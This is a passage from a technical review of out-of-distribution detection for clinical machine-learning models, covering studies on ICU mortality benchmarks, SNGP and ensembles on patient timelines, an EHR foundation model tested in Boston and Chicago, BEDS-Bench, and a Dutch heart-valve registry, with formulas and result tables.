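Azizmalayeri and colleagues excluded patients with missing values and left out some MIMIC-IV measurements that staff had not recorded for most patients. This let all 24 detectors run on the same complete tables, but it removed the pattern of missing data, which is one of the more obvious signs of a new setting.

Suppose a model learned from a hospital where nearly every intensive care patient has a blood pH measurement, and then moves to one where only the sickest do. A missing pH value would be a sign that something had changed, but the benchmark would exclude any patient without one before the detector was applied. The features that count measurements keep some of this information, because they distinguish a patient with two pH readings from one with twenty, but they cannot show what happens when there are none.

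The exclusion also makes the results harder to apply. A hospital cannot refuse to score patients with gaps in their records, so it has to fill the gaps, and the method it chooses will affect the novelty scores. The benchmark does not measure the size of this effect for any of the detectors.

### Capturing extreme activations

The same group then tried to fix the confidence-based scores. In *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024) consider networks whose last layer is linear. They prove that if the probability of one class tends to 1 as a feature grows, at least one activation in the last hidden layer must grow without limit. Extreme activations can therefore be used to flag out-of-distribution inputs that the predicted probability misses.

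Let h(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer and f(x) the original novelty score. The corrected score is

f(x) + λ · g(x), where g(x) = ‖max(h(x) − τ, 0)‖₂

Only activations above the threshold τ contribute to g. With τ = 4 and activations of 2, 5 and 9, the excesses are 0, 1 and 5, and g is √(0² + 1² + 5²), or about 5.1. Setting τ and λ does not require OOD patients. For tabular data, the researchers set τ to 1.1 times the 99.9th percentile of activations among in-distribution validation patients. They chose λ so that the two terms have the same average size in that group.

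This choice of λ makes the correction abrupt. If only 2% of validation patients have any activation above τ, their added terms must average 50 times the mean size of the original score. A patient whose highest activation is just below τ gets no correction, while one whose highest activation is well above it moves to the top of the list. This is desirable for a typing error, but it could also happen to a very sick patient of a familiar type.

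The table shows results for a ResNet trained on eICU, with one feature at a time multiplied by 10, 100 or 1,000.

| Detector | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.479 | 0.306 | 0.132 |
| Maximum class probability, corrected | 0.695 | 0.873 | 0.936 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.778 | 0.917 | 0.936 |
| Mahalanobis distance, corrected | 0.776 | 0.918 | 0.936 |

The correction reversed the failure, so larger errors became easier to detect. It made little difference with a transformer, raising the AUROC at a factor of 1,000 from 0.717 to 0.735. It also did not fix every detector on the ResNet. At the same factor, the AUROC of a detector that examines correlations between activations rose from 0.068 to 0.240, still far worse than guessing.

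The researchers also swapped eICU and MIMIC-IV. After the correction, all the detectors scored above 0.5, and maximum class probability improved by an average of 41.1%, which apparently means percentage points. The gains were larger when the models were trained on MIMIC-IV, where overconfidence had been worse.

For a hospital, the comparison with Mahalanobis distance matters more than the size of the improvement. The corrected probability only matched Mahalanobis distance for errors of a factor of 1,000, and did worse for smaller errors. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that Mahalanobis distance is not reliable everywhere, citing an image model on which it scored 0.311. Their method lets users keep another detector and still catch extreme inputs.

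They did not test it on withheld patient groups from the same database, and there is little reason to expect it to help there. A patient with a new disease and moderately abnormal values may produce no extreme activation, which leaves g at zero and the novelty score unchanged. The method addresses the failure described by the theorems about ReLU networks, but not the detection of near-OOD patients, which the benchmark had identified as the unsolved problem.

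### Mahalanobis distance outside intensive care

Mahalanobis distance failed in a study of tumor samples. Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, trained a network to classify sarcomas from DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on the DNA, and treated brain tumors as OOD. Mahalanobis distance on the network's internal features scored 0.607. The average distance to the five nearest training samples scored 0.974, and a method that checks whether a sample points in the same direction as any known tumor class scored 0.975.

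The poor result probably comes from the covariance matrix. The network had 832 training samples from 65 tumor classes, and the detector used 500 internal features, which leaves very little data for estimating how the features vary together. Squared distance from the training average, which needs no covariance matrix, scored 0.905. The problem should be much smaller for a mortality model, which has two classes and tens of thousands of patients, but it could recur in a small hospital or with a model that distinguishes many diagnoses.

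The data were molecular, and the groups differed far more obviously than two kinds of intensive care patient do. But Alom and colleagues also included a harder clinical test, using 33 tumors that a classifier already in clinical use had misclassified and whose types were absent from the training data. The direction-based method separated these tumors from familiar samples with an average AUROC of 0.976.

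### Detectors that ask which differences matter

All the density models above give an unusual value the same weight whether or not the prediction depends on it. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* (Lu and Ishwaran, 2026) proposes a detector, OutPro, that considers only the features that matter for the outcome. It works with continuous outcomes and survival times, which most detectors from image research were not designed for.

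OutPro starts with a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained on the clinical outcome. Each tree sorts patients by rules such as "lactate above 3 and age below 60". To test whether age matters, OutPro removes the age condition from a rule and checks whether the outcomes of the patients covered by the rule change. It keeps the features that pass this test. For a new patient, OutPro relaxes one condition at a time and finds training patients who often fall under the same rules. The novelty score is the average distance to those patients, calculated only on the selected features.

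Lu and Ishwaran compared OutPro with other detectors on 61 public regression datasets, using artificial anomalies. OutPro did best when the anomalies changed how features vary together or went beyond the observed range. Older methods, including the local outlier factor, did better when the anomalies only distorted the tails of individual features. The tests favored OutPro, however, because the researchers altered only the 10% of features that best predicted the outcome, so a detector could ignore the other features without missing any anomalies. In a hospital, such a detector might miss a faulty sensor or an unusual patient if the abnormality was in a feature that had not helped predict outcomes for earlier patients. Lu and Ishwaran also applied OutPro to survival after esophageal cancer, where its scores revealed shifts related to the surgical removal of lymph nodes.

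Lu and Ishwaran's simulations show that shifting a value does not necessarily make it abnormal, a problem with artificial OOD data that also affects the health-record studies. If a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation moves it by about 0.07. When two independent features shift by that amount, about 86% of the altered records still lie within the original range. Counting all the altered records as OOD would penalize a detector for correctly accepting most of them. Lu and Ishwaran therefore label a shifted record in this simulation as anomalous only if at least one value leaves the range.

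### Familiar patients in the test data

Detection scores can also be too high because the in-distribution test patients are too similar to the training patients. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from a set of labeled examples without further training. They used 14 tables from many fields, only a few of them medical. They grouped the rows by the person, place or period they came from, and tested whether a detector could accept rows from new groups while rejecting rows from an unknown class.

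On six of these tasks, Wu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing in-distribution test rows. Random splitting took the rows from groups that also appeared among the labeled examples, while the alternative took them from new groups. Random splitting raised the detection AUROC of all eight detectors by 5 to 16 points and changed their ranking. Mahalanobis distance in the model's internal representation gained the most.

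Overlap between patients in the training and test data could have affected the Amsterdam results. Several of those tests used one record per patient per day, and the paper reports a 70/15/15 split into training, validation and test data without stating whether all of a patient's days stayed together. If they did not, a patient's Monday record may have been in the training data and their Tuesday record in the test data. In-distribution test records would then receive unusually low novelty scores, making the OOD groups look easier to detect than they would be among new patients. Repeating the analysis with each patient's records kept in a single split would show whether this affected the results.

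Results from the foundation models also weaken the case for using transformers to prevent overconfidence. In the intensive care benchmark, the transformer's confidence never failed as badly as the other networks' did. But TabPFN also uses a transformer, and on tabular data from dementia patients its maximum class probability had a detection AUROC below 0.25, while the distance to the nearest examples scored above 0.80.

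Wu and colleagues' own detector, CCD, leaves out each known group in turn, records how its members score when the model has no examples from that group, and compares new rows with those scores. Averaged over the 14 tables, CCD reached 0.818, compared with 0.744 for a tuned nearest-neighbor detector. CCD is designed to accept new groups and reject new classes, so it cannot be applied unchanged to a mortality model, where every patient either dies or survives and no new class can appear. The calibration step could still be useful. With eICU, researchers could leave out each hospital in turn to learn how ordinary patients from an unfamiliar hospital score, then flag only patients whose scores are unusual even compared with those.

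## Tests on models that read the patient's timeline

Most of the models in the previous experiments took a row of summary features for each patient. These included the transformer in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' benchmark, which applied attention to features rather than events. Dusenberry and colleagues' recurrent networks processed events in time order, but the experiments included no OOD patients.

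A timeline model takes a list of events as input. Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, turn each measurement into a token that records what staff measured, when, and the value. For example, a heart rate of 88 five hours after admission is one token. Their transformer converts each token into a list of numbers, uses attention to combine information across tokens, and averages the results into a single representation of the patient, which it uses to predict the risk of death.

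This makes detection harder in some ways. Two rows with the same features have an obvious distance, but two timelines may differ in length, timing and content, and Lindenmeyer and colleagues doubt that a strict distance between such patients is possible. A detector that uses the internal representation also depends on what the averaging preserves. If a patient has 340 tokens and an error shifts one by 20 units, the average moves by only 0.06. In a row of summary features, the same error would appear at full size in the maximum.

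A timeline keeps the order of events. Two patients can have nearly the same summary features even if one patient's heart rate rose before their blood pressure fell and the other's rose after. Only a detector with access to the sequence could respond to that difference.

### Why ensemble members agree between known patients

The same group had already tested ensembles of this kind of model in *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, 2024). They trained an ensemble of 33 transformers, and a separate transformer with two Bayesian layers, on the 21,139 MIMIC-III stays from the earlier Pacmed experiments. They had no OOD patients and instead tested whether disagreement gave any information about a prediction beyond the predicted risk.

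Removing the half of the test patients with the highest mutual information raised the ensemble's prediction AUROC by 0.056. Repeating the test with mutual information ranked only among patients with similar predicted risks reduced the gain to 0.014 for the ensemble, and from 0.037 to 0.002 for the Bayesian transformer. Most of the benefit therefore came from the link between uncertainty and risk. However, the test patients resembled the training patients, so there may have been little epistemic uncertainty to find.

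They begin explaining the failure with a toy dataset that has one input. The points form small clusters that alternate between high and low values, and a trained network's predictions follow the zigzag. When the researchers removed some clusters, the predictions formed a straight line across each gap. Other members of an ensemble would predict almost the same line, because the data fix both of its ends. Beyond the edge of the data, only one end is fixed, so small differences in slope can at least make the members' predictions diverge.

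The gaps in the toy data stand for patients with individually ordinary values in a combination that no training patient had. Lindenmeyer and colleagues think such patients may matter more in medicine than extreme values caused by faulty data entry.

### A Gaussian-process output layer

In the 2025 study, the group used the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), a method from *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022). SNGP changes an ordinary network in two places.

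The first change is in the hidden layers. A network can give two very different patients almost the same representation if the difference between them does not help to predict the outcome. SNGP limits this with residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x, and with spectral normalization, which scales down the weights so that the correction changes at most α times as fast as the input. If M such layers keep the number of dimensions the same and α is below 1, then

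(1 − α)ᴹ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ᴹ · d(x, x′)

Here d is the distance between two patients' inputs and h(x) is the final hidden representation. With α = 0.5 and three layers, two patients whose inputs are 10 units apart have final representations between 1.25 and 33.75 units apart, so the representations cannot be identical. With ten layers, the lower limit drops to 0.01 units, which guarantees very little separation. Most networks also compress their input into fewer dimensions, which makes it impossible to preserve distances exactly, so Liu and colleagues aim to preserve them approximately.

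The second change replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, which assumes that patients with similar representations have similar log-odds. It measures similarity as

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2)

The similarity k between two patients is 1 if their representations are identical, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The variance of the log-odds is lower near training patients and approaches a fixed maximum, here 1, far from all of them. With a single training patient whose log-odds are known exactly, the variance for a new patient is 1 − k², which is 0 at the same point, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2.

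An exact Gaussian process compares every pair of training patients, and its cost grows with the cube of their number. SNGP uses a cheaper approximation:

1. It passes h(x) through D cosine functions with fixed random weights W and offsets b, which gives Φ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(−W h(x) + b). The product Φ(x)ᵀΦ(x′) approximates the similarity k.
2. Training fits the output weights β together with the hidden layers, as in an ordinary network. The log-odds are Φ(x)ᵀβ.
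3. A final pass over the training patients, whose predicted risks are pᵢ, adds up the matrix Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Φ(xᵢ)Φ(xᵢ)ᵀ.
4. The novelty score of a new patient is the variance of the log-odds, Φ(x)ᵀ Σ Φ(x).

Because a cosine always lies between −1 and 1, the log-odds cannot grow without limit as they do in a ReLU network.

The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) rates SNGP as equal to a deep ensemble at OOD detection, with close to the computation of one network. It also notes that SNGP does not capture the uncertainty that arises when several quite different solutions fit the data. Earlier results on health records were less encouraging. DUE, the similar detector in the Amsterdam comparison, did not perform better on patients who were further from discharge.

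### Scrambled patients

Lindenmeyer and colleagues compared an ensemble of eight ordinary transformers with four SNGP transformers whose predictions and variances they averaged. The task was again to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of 17 variables in MIMIC-III. The ensemble's novelty score was the spread of its members' outputs.

The OOD patients were real patients with tokens in their records replaced. The first test used random numbers as replacements. The second used tokens from other patients, so every measurement was realistic but the combination might not be. The share of replaced tokens varied between patients. Each detector's threshold was set so that it flagged 30% of the ordinary test patients.

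| | Ensemble | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction AUROC | 0.858 | 0.855 |
| Patients with random tokens missed | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Patients with swapped tokens missed | 33.7% | 22.3% |

SNGP detected more of the patients with scrambled records and predicted death about equally well. The random tokens were easy to detect, but the ensemble missed some patients even when more than half of their tokens had been replaced. The swapped tokens are closer to what a hospital would want to detect, and SNGP's advantage on them was about 11 percentage points.

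This threshold flags 30% of ordinary patients, more than the 20% that Meijerink and colleagues think a hospital would accept. A detector that guessed at random would miss 70% of the scrambled patients at this threshold. Results at one threshold also do not determine the detection AUROC, which on the swapped patients could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.93 for SNGP and from 0.46 to 0.90 for the ensemble.

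Some of the misses are probably correct decisions, because a record with only a few swapped tokens is still nearly the same as the original. By the average counts in the 2024 study, about three quarters of the tokens come from six measurements that staff take roughly every hour, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and swapping one normal heart rate for another changes little. Each swapped token also keeps its own timestamp, which may reveal the swap in a short record but not in a long one.

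Lindenmeyer and colleagues also suspect the transformer. Spectral normalization covered its feed-forward layers, but neither standard attention nor averaging the tokens preserves distances. On two-dimensional toy data, where every layer preserved distances, SNGP missed no OOD points, while the ensemble missed nearly all the points in the gaps between stripes of data. Averaging the tokens could also make heavily scrambled patients look ordinary, because the average of hundreds of tokens from other people should lie close to the average of the whole population.

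It is also unclear how closely the scrambled patients resemble real unfamiliar ones. The researchers acknowledge that some may combine attributes that never occur together. Patients with a diagnosis withheld from training, or patients from a second hospital, would be a better test. It would also be useful to try Mahalanobis distance on the ordinary transformers. That method did well in the benchmark of 24 detectors, and the comparison would show whether the special output layer is needed.

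### Implicit and explicit priors

In a second study, *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, the same five researchers (Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025) attribute the difference to the prior, meaning the assumptions a method makes about the link between features and outcome before it has any data. A Gaussian process has an explicit prior, under which data from very dissimilar patients carry no information about a new one. An ensemble's prior is implicit in its random starting weights and training procedure, and training may erase it.

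In this study, researchers trained fully connected networks on 34 features, not timelines, from 7,664 men with prostate cancer in a US screening trial, 536 of whom died of the disease within 13 years. They compared SNGP with an ensemble of 500 networks and a Bayesian neural network, but did not test any of them on OOD patients. All three had a prediction AUROC of about 0.86 and were equally well calibrated.

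Blattmann and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the log-odds. Predictions were worse for the more uncertain patients with SNGP, as they should be, but better for the more uncertain patients with the other two methods. The researchers hypothesize that training hardly penalizes differences in log-odds between models when the risk p is close to 0% or 100%, so their log-odds can differ more there. Under a simple approximation, the variance of the log-odds is then proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)).

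If so, the choice of scale decides who receives a flag. The table converts this formula into standard deviations, in arbitrary units.

| Predicted risk | Spread of the log-odds | Spread of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.50 |

Predictions are most uncertain for patients with the lowest predicted risk when uncertainty is measured in log-odds, but for patients with a predicted risk near 50% when it is measured in probability. The probability result fits the pattern in Dusenberry and colleagues' networks.

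Blattmann and colleagues built a toy dataset to separate the effect of risk from that of scarce data. The amount of data varied along one axis and the chance of the outcome along the other. SNGP's uncertainty followed the amount of data, while the uncertainty of the ensemble and the Bayesian network mostly followed the randomness in the outcome.

They conclude that SNGP's uncertainty depends only on proximity to the training data. That is slightly too strong under the formula from Liu and colleagues, which contains the same factor p(1 − p). A training patient with a risk of 50% adds about 13 times as much to Σ⁻¹ as one with a risk of 2%. A thousand training patients who almost all survived would therefore reduce the uncertainty around them less than a thousand with mixed outcomes would.

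An older and much larger study of real timelines gives reason for caution. Li, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Bayesian Gaussian processes for uncertainty estimation in electronic health records*, put Gaussian-process outputs on a transformer that processed UK patients' diagnoses and drugs. One task, with data from 788,880 patients, was to predict a first diagnosis of heart failure within six months. With the Gaussian process alone, wrong predictions had about the same uncertainty as correct ones, or even less. Adding probability distributions to the embeddings fixed this, but those embeddings did about as well without the Gaussian process.

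Li and colleagues describe no step that preserves distances inside the transformer, and the lack of one may be the reason. In a toy example by Liu and colleagues, a Gaussian-process layer without spectral normalization also stayed confident away from the training data. If that is the reason, standard attention could cause the same problem in SNGP transformers.

### A foundation model in Boston and Chicago

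A foundation model learns general patterns from a large dataset before anyone adapts it to a particular task. In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model to predict the next token in a patient's timeline, using adult hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV from 2008 to 2019. They then applied it to admissions at the University of Chicago from March 2020 to March 2022, so the hospital, the period and the diseases all changed at once.

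Their tokens record each laboratory value or vital sign only as one of ten ranges, each holding a tenth of the training values. If the top range for heart rate starts at 110, then 115 and a mistyped 850 produce the same token. Such an error cannot push the model toward extreme confidence, but no detector that works on these tokens can find it.

For detection, Burkhart and colleagues took the model's representation of the first 24 hours of each admission and trained an isolation forest on the MIMIC-IV training set. Each of its 100 trees repeatedly picks one dimension of the representation at random and cuts the data at a random value. An unusual patient tends to end up alone after few cuts. If h̄ is a patient's average number of cuts and c is a constant that depends on the size of the dataset, the novelty score is

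s = 2^(−h̄/c)

A patient with h̄ = c scores 0.5, and one who needs half as many cuts scores 0.71.

The forest flagged 9% of the MIMIC-IV test admissions and 48% of those in Chicago. Burkhart and colleagues compare the two groups but do not report a detection AUROC.

| | Boston, flagged | Boston, not flagged | Chicago, flagged | Chicago, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 7,811 | 82,429 | 26,074 | 27,917 |
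| Average tokens in the first 24 hours | 467 | 62 | 463 | 352 |
| In intensive care within 24 hours | 87.1% | 7.6% | 20.2% | 9.0% |
| On a ventilator within 24 hours | 39.6% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Died in hospital | 10.7% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 1.5% |

In Boston, the flag mostly marks severity, or at least intensive care. Based on these figures, it flagged about 80% of the patients who were on a ventilator in the first day, but only about 1% of those who were not in intensive care. The model also had plenty of patients like the flagged ones to learn from, since the forest flagged 27,941 admissions in the training set, with almost the same death rate.

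Severity of illness cannot explain the result in Chicago. About 14% of patients were in intensive care within a day in both cities, and the overall death rates were similar, at 2.2% and 2.7%. Yet among patients who were not in intensive care in the first day, the forest flagged about 45% in Chicago. The most likely cause is a difference in record-keeping. The average Chicago record had 405 tokens, compared with 97 in Boston, probably because MIMIC-IV contains few routine vital signs from ordinary wards. A stable ward patient with regular measurements would then be unlike anyone in the training data, although a doctor would find nothing unusual. COVID-19 may have contributed, but the published figures do not separate its effect from that of the change of hospital.

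Burkhart and colleagues found that higher novelty scores went with more deaths and longer stays in both cities, and they consider such measures promising as early signs of risk. But a score that predicts risk well will flag many patients who resemble those in the training data when used as an OOD alarm. To tell novelty from severity, one could compare flagged and unflagged patients on the same type of ward, with records of similar length.

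They also tested how well three versions of the model predicted four outcomes. For the first, they fitted a logistic regression to the model's representations. For the second, they trained the model further on each outcome (fine-tuning), using MIMIC-IV data. For the third, they continued the fine-tuning on 6,997 admissions from Chicago. They predicted intensive care and ventilation only for patients who had received neither in the first 24 hours.

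| Outcome | Boston, fine-tuned on MIMIC-IV | Chicago, no fine-tuning | Chicago, fine-tuned on MIMIC-IV | Chicago, also fine-tuned locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.910 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.789 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Intensive care | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Ventilation | 0.867 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

Local fine-tuning greatly improved predictions of intensive care and ventilation, which depend on a hospital's policies and free beds, but slightly worsened predictions of death and long stays. The local training set contained only about 150 deaths and came from patients first admitted in the opening weeks of the pandemic, which may have made it a poor guide to later patients.

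The flag would not have helped anyone anticipate these results. After fine-tuning on MIMIC-IV, AUROC was higher for flagged than for unflagged patients on all four outcomes in both cities. For deaths in Chicago, it was 0.908 for flagged patients and 0.905 for unflagged patients. The flag also comes from the model before any fine-tuning, so the same 48% of Chicago admissions were flagged whether the AUROC for intensive care was 0.529 or 0.766.

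Burkhart and colleagues call their detector relatively simple and suggest density estimation for future work. A model trained to predict the next token already provides a density-based score, namely how improbable a patient's events are under the model. For text, this measure is called perplexity. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested perplexity on a small general-purpose language model, where it separated clinical text from the model's usual kind of text with a detection AUROC of 0.859. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.757, and the paper's own detector, which uses attention to pool token representations, scored 0.864.

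That test is much easier than finding an unusual patient, because clinical notes differ from general text in vocabulary and style. Even so, at 95% sensitivity, perplexity flagged 65% of the ordinary text and the paper's own detector flagged 57%. Perplexity scored 0.483, slightly worse than guessing, on another collection labeled only as reports.

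## Whether flagged patients receive worse predictions

Burkhart and colleagues' detector flagged almost half of the admissions in Chicago, yet the fine-tuned model ranked the flagged patients by risk of death as well as it ranked the rest. A model can predict well for a patient whom a detector correctly flags as unusual. It can also predict badly for a patient who resembles thousands of training patients, for instance because the outcome depends on something that nobody recorded. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag patients who are unusual or patients whose predictions are likely to be wrong.

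### Difference or error

Zadorozhny and colleagues call real-time OOD detection a crucial safety check. The best argument for flagging patients who differ from the training data is that nobody can measure a prediction's error in time to act on it. A hospital learns whether a prediction was right only after the patient has died or gone home, and it can estimate a model's error only for kinds of patients whose outcomes it already knows. It has no such outcomes for the first patient with a new disease, so the doctor has no grounds for relying on the prediction, even if it turns out to be correct.

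The argument for checking whether flagged patients receive worse predictions is that every patient differs from the training data in some way, and many differences have no effect on the prediction. Ulmer and colleagues had counted it as a failure when models trained on one sex were no less certain about the other. In *BEDS-Bench*, Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues (2021) found that such models predicted equally well for both sexes, and they consider it incorrect to expect lower confidence in that case. In their view, a high detection AUROC is desirable only where the model fails to generalize. Unnecessary flags also take up a doctor's time and may lead the doctor to ignore a useful prediction.

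This second view is hard to apply in practice to a new group of patients. Avati and colleagues could tell that their models worked for women because they had the women's outcomes, but a new group's outcomes are known only later. Even then, predictions can be good on average for the group but bad for some of its members.

A detector uses only the patient's features, so it can identify likely prediction errors only by measuring how much the patient differs from the training data. Its usefulness depends on how strongly that difference correlates with error, which researchers can test on past patients whose outcomes are known.

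### Prediction and confidence in BEDS-Bench

The BEDS-Bench benchmark measures prediction and confidence on the same patients. Avati and colleagues combined MIMIC-III with records from 2010 to 2018 from a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China. The two hospitals used different codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests, so they translated what they could and dropped the rest. This left 36,909 American adults, 7,651 American newborns and 12,293 Chinese children. They also split the MIMIC-III patients by sex and the adults by age.

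Seven types of model used data from the first 24 hours of each admission to predict death in hospital, a further stay of more than three days, and one of more than seven days. Six of the models took yes-or-no indicators for the codes in the record, along with age and fluid volumes. The indicators apparently showed that staff had ordered a test but not its result, which may be why these six models predicted adult deaths with an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.74.

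The table shows results for death in hospital. SNGP is the network with a Gaussian-process output layer that Lindenmeyer and colleagues later used on timelines. Confidence is measured by the entropy of the predicted risk. In each prediction column, the first figure is for test patients from the training group and the second is for the new group.

| Trained on → tested on | Random forest, prediction AUROC | Random forest, detection AUROC | SNGP, prediction AUROC | SNGP, detection AUROC |
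|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults → Chinese children | 0.736 → 0.567 | 0.684 | 0.710 → 0.528 | 0.309 |
| Chinese children → American adults | 0.834 → 0.500 | 0.799 | 0.799 → 0.492 | 0.795 |
| Men → women | 0.814 → 0.823 | 0.492 | 0.764 → 0.751 | 0.496 |
| Ages 15–50 → over 80 | 0.784 → 0.623 | 0.778 | 0.717 → 0.600 | 0.726 |

The results for men and women support Avati and colleagues' argument. For all seven models, in both directions, prediction AUROC changed by no more than 0.025 and detection AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.51.

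When models were trained on the adults and tested on the Chinese children, or the reverse, most predicted little better than chance. A warning would have been justified on either view, but only some of the models gave one. SNGP was usually more confident about the children than about the adults it had trained on, although its predictions for the children were close to chance. The most extreme case involved two models trained on newborns and tested on adults. SNGP had a detection AUROC of 1.000 and an ordinary neural network had 0.000, but both ranked the adults worse than chance.

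Results from testing on newborns deserve little weight. Only 0.5% of newborns died, which leaves about eight deaths in the test set, so moving one death from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the AUROC by about 0.12. Models trained on adults had AUROCs from 0.122 to 0.946 on newborns.

The calibration results are also hard to use. Avati and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk across bands of predicted risk, and concluded that every model became poorly calibrated on OOD patients other than newborns. But the models were poorly calibrated on familiar patients too. Those trained on adults had errors between 0.175 and 0.221 on adults. Since 13.3% of the adults died, a model that gave everyone a risk of zero would have had an error of about 0.133. Six of the seven models trained on adults had a lower error on the Chinese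 children than on the adults, perhaps only because fewer of the children died.

### Detection scores when outcomes are rare

In the benchmark's age test, the models predicted worse for patients over 80 and were also less confident about them. A hospital would want confidence to fall with accuracy in this way, but the results on the other two tasks cast doubt on whether it does. The next table gives results for logistic regression trained on patients aged 15 to 50.

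| Outcome | How common, ages 15–50 | How common, over 80 | Prediction AUROC, ages 15–50 | Prediction AUROC, over 80 | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 7.2% | 19.9% | 0.767 | 0.611 | 0.713 |
| More than 3 further days | 70.4% | 78.7% | 0.722 | 0.558 | 0.255 |
| More than 7 further days | 38.5% | 42.4% | 0.701 | 0.550 | 0.603 |

The patients over 80 are the same people in every row, so they were equally unfamiliar each time. Prediction AUROC fell by about 0.16 for every outcome, but detection AUROC ranged from 0.713 to 0.255, probably because the model gave older patients a higher probability of every outcome. A higher probability raises the entropy for death, which is rare, by moving the prediction closer to 50%, and lowers it for a stay of more than three days, which is common, by moving the prediction further from 50%. The score therefore depended on how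 common the outcome was.

Avati and colleagues point out that low confidence can mean either a predicted risk near 50% or a predicted risk near the cutoff that best separates patients with the outcome from those without it. These two definitions match when half of all patients have the outcome but differ when few do.

Suppose a mortality model gives most survivors a risk of 5% and most patients who die a risk of 20%, and the best cutoff is 10%. If it gives a group of OOD patients a risk of 35%, their entropy is 0.93 bits, compared with 0.29 and 0.72 for in-distribution patients at 5% and 20%, so the detection AUROC is very high. But these OOD patients are also the furthest above the cutoff, so one could equally describe their predictions as unusually confident predictions of death. OOD patients with a risk of 10% would be exactly at the cutoff, where the prediction favors neither outcome,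 but their entropy would be only 0.47 bits and the detection AUROC would be lower.

Avati and colleagues conclude that rare outcomes make detection by entropy a little less well defined, and that most of the information about how a model behaves on OOD patients comes from its prediction AUROC and calibration. The objection to entropy applies to scores based on a single predicted risk. Disagreement within an ensemble does not need a cutoff, although it can also rise with risk.

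### Two checks on each prediction

A hospital could also check separately whether a patient differs from the training data and whether the model is likely to be wrong. *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction* (Nicora, Rios and colleagues, 2022) proposes two principles for deciding whether to trust a single prediction. The patient must be similar to the training set (the density principle), and the model must perform well on the training patients who most resemble that patient (the local fit principle). Nicora and colleagues demonstrated the two principles together on simulated data and on predictions of death in intensive care.

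For example, a patient with heart failure and liver disease might pass the density check because the training data contain 200 similar patients. If the model predicted the wrong outcome for 70 of them, the prediction for this patient would still fail the local fit check, though an OOD detector alone would have accepted it.

The local fit check could pass too many predictions unless the similar patients come from separate data, because an overfitted model looks more accurate on its training patients than on new ones. The check will also tend to fail patients whose chance of the outcome is close to 50%, even though no model could predict better for them. It is of little use for very unfamiliar patients, because even the most similar training patients are not very similar to them.

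Some of the same researchers later built an automated tool on a related idea. Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2025) report in *RelAI* that predictions the tool classified as reliable were more accurate in a case study on multiple sclerosis. Reliable predictions were also associated with patients' sex, place of residence and eye symptoms, so a hospital that withheld the unreliable ones would do so more often for some groups than others.

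### Heart valves, intensive care quality and falls

The most direct evidence that unusual patients receive worse predictions comes from *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026), a study of 10,693 patients who received a new aortic valve through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. The data came from a national heart registry, which hospitals fill in from their health records. The researchers trained a logistic regression on four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had served once as the test set.

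The study used the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, trained on patients from the development hospitals, as the novelty score. A patient at the fifth hospital counted as OOD if their score was above the 90th percentile of scores in the development data. The main performance measure was the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 for patients who died and 0 for the rest. Lower scores indicate better predictions.

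At all five hospitals, the Brier score was markedly worse for OOD patients than for others. At Hospital 4, error rose gradually with the novelty score and then sharply among the most unusual tenth of patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues would still use that model at the hospitals where it was developed, if a detector withholds predictions for highly dissimilar patients.

Part of the difference may come from how the Brier score is calculated. If every patient in a group has a 3% risk and the model predicts exactly 3%, the score is 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.029. For a group with a 6% risk and equally perfect predictions, it is 0.056. Unusual heart patients are probably sicker on average, so their Brier score would be worse even if the model predicted their risk perfectly. Prediction AUROC also differed between the two groups, according to the appendix, so the scoring effect is unlikely to explain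 the whole difference. However, there were few deaths. Hospital 4 had about 78 among 2,005 patients, so a tenth of its patients would include only about eight deaths if they were evenly spread.

The researchers also asked how the model would have performed if the fifth hospital's patients had resembled those in the development data. They gave each patient the weight

ω(x) = f_dev(x) / f_ext(x)

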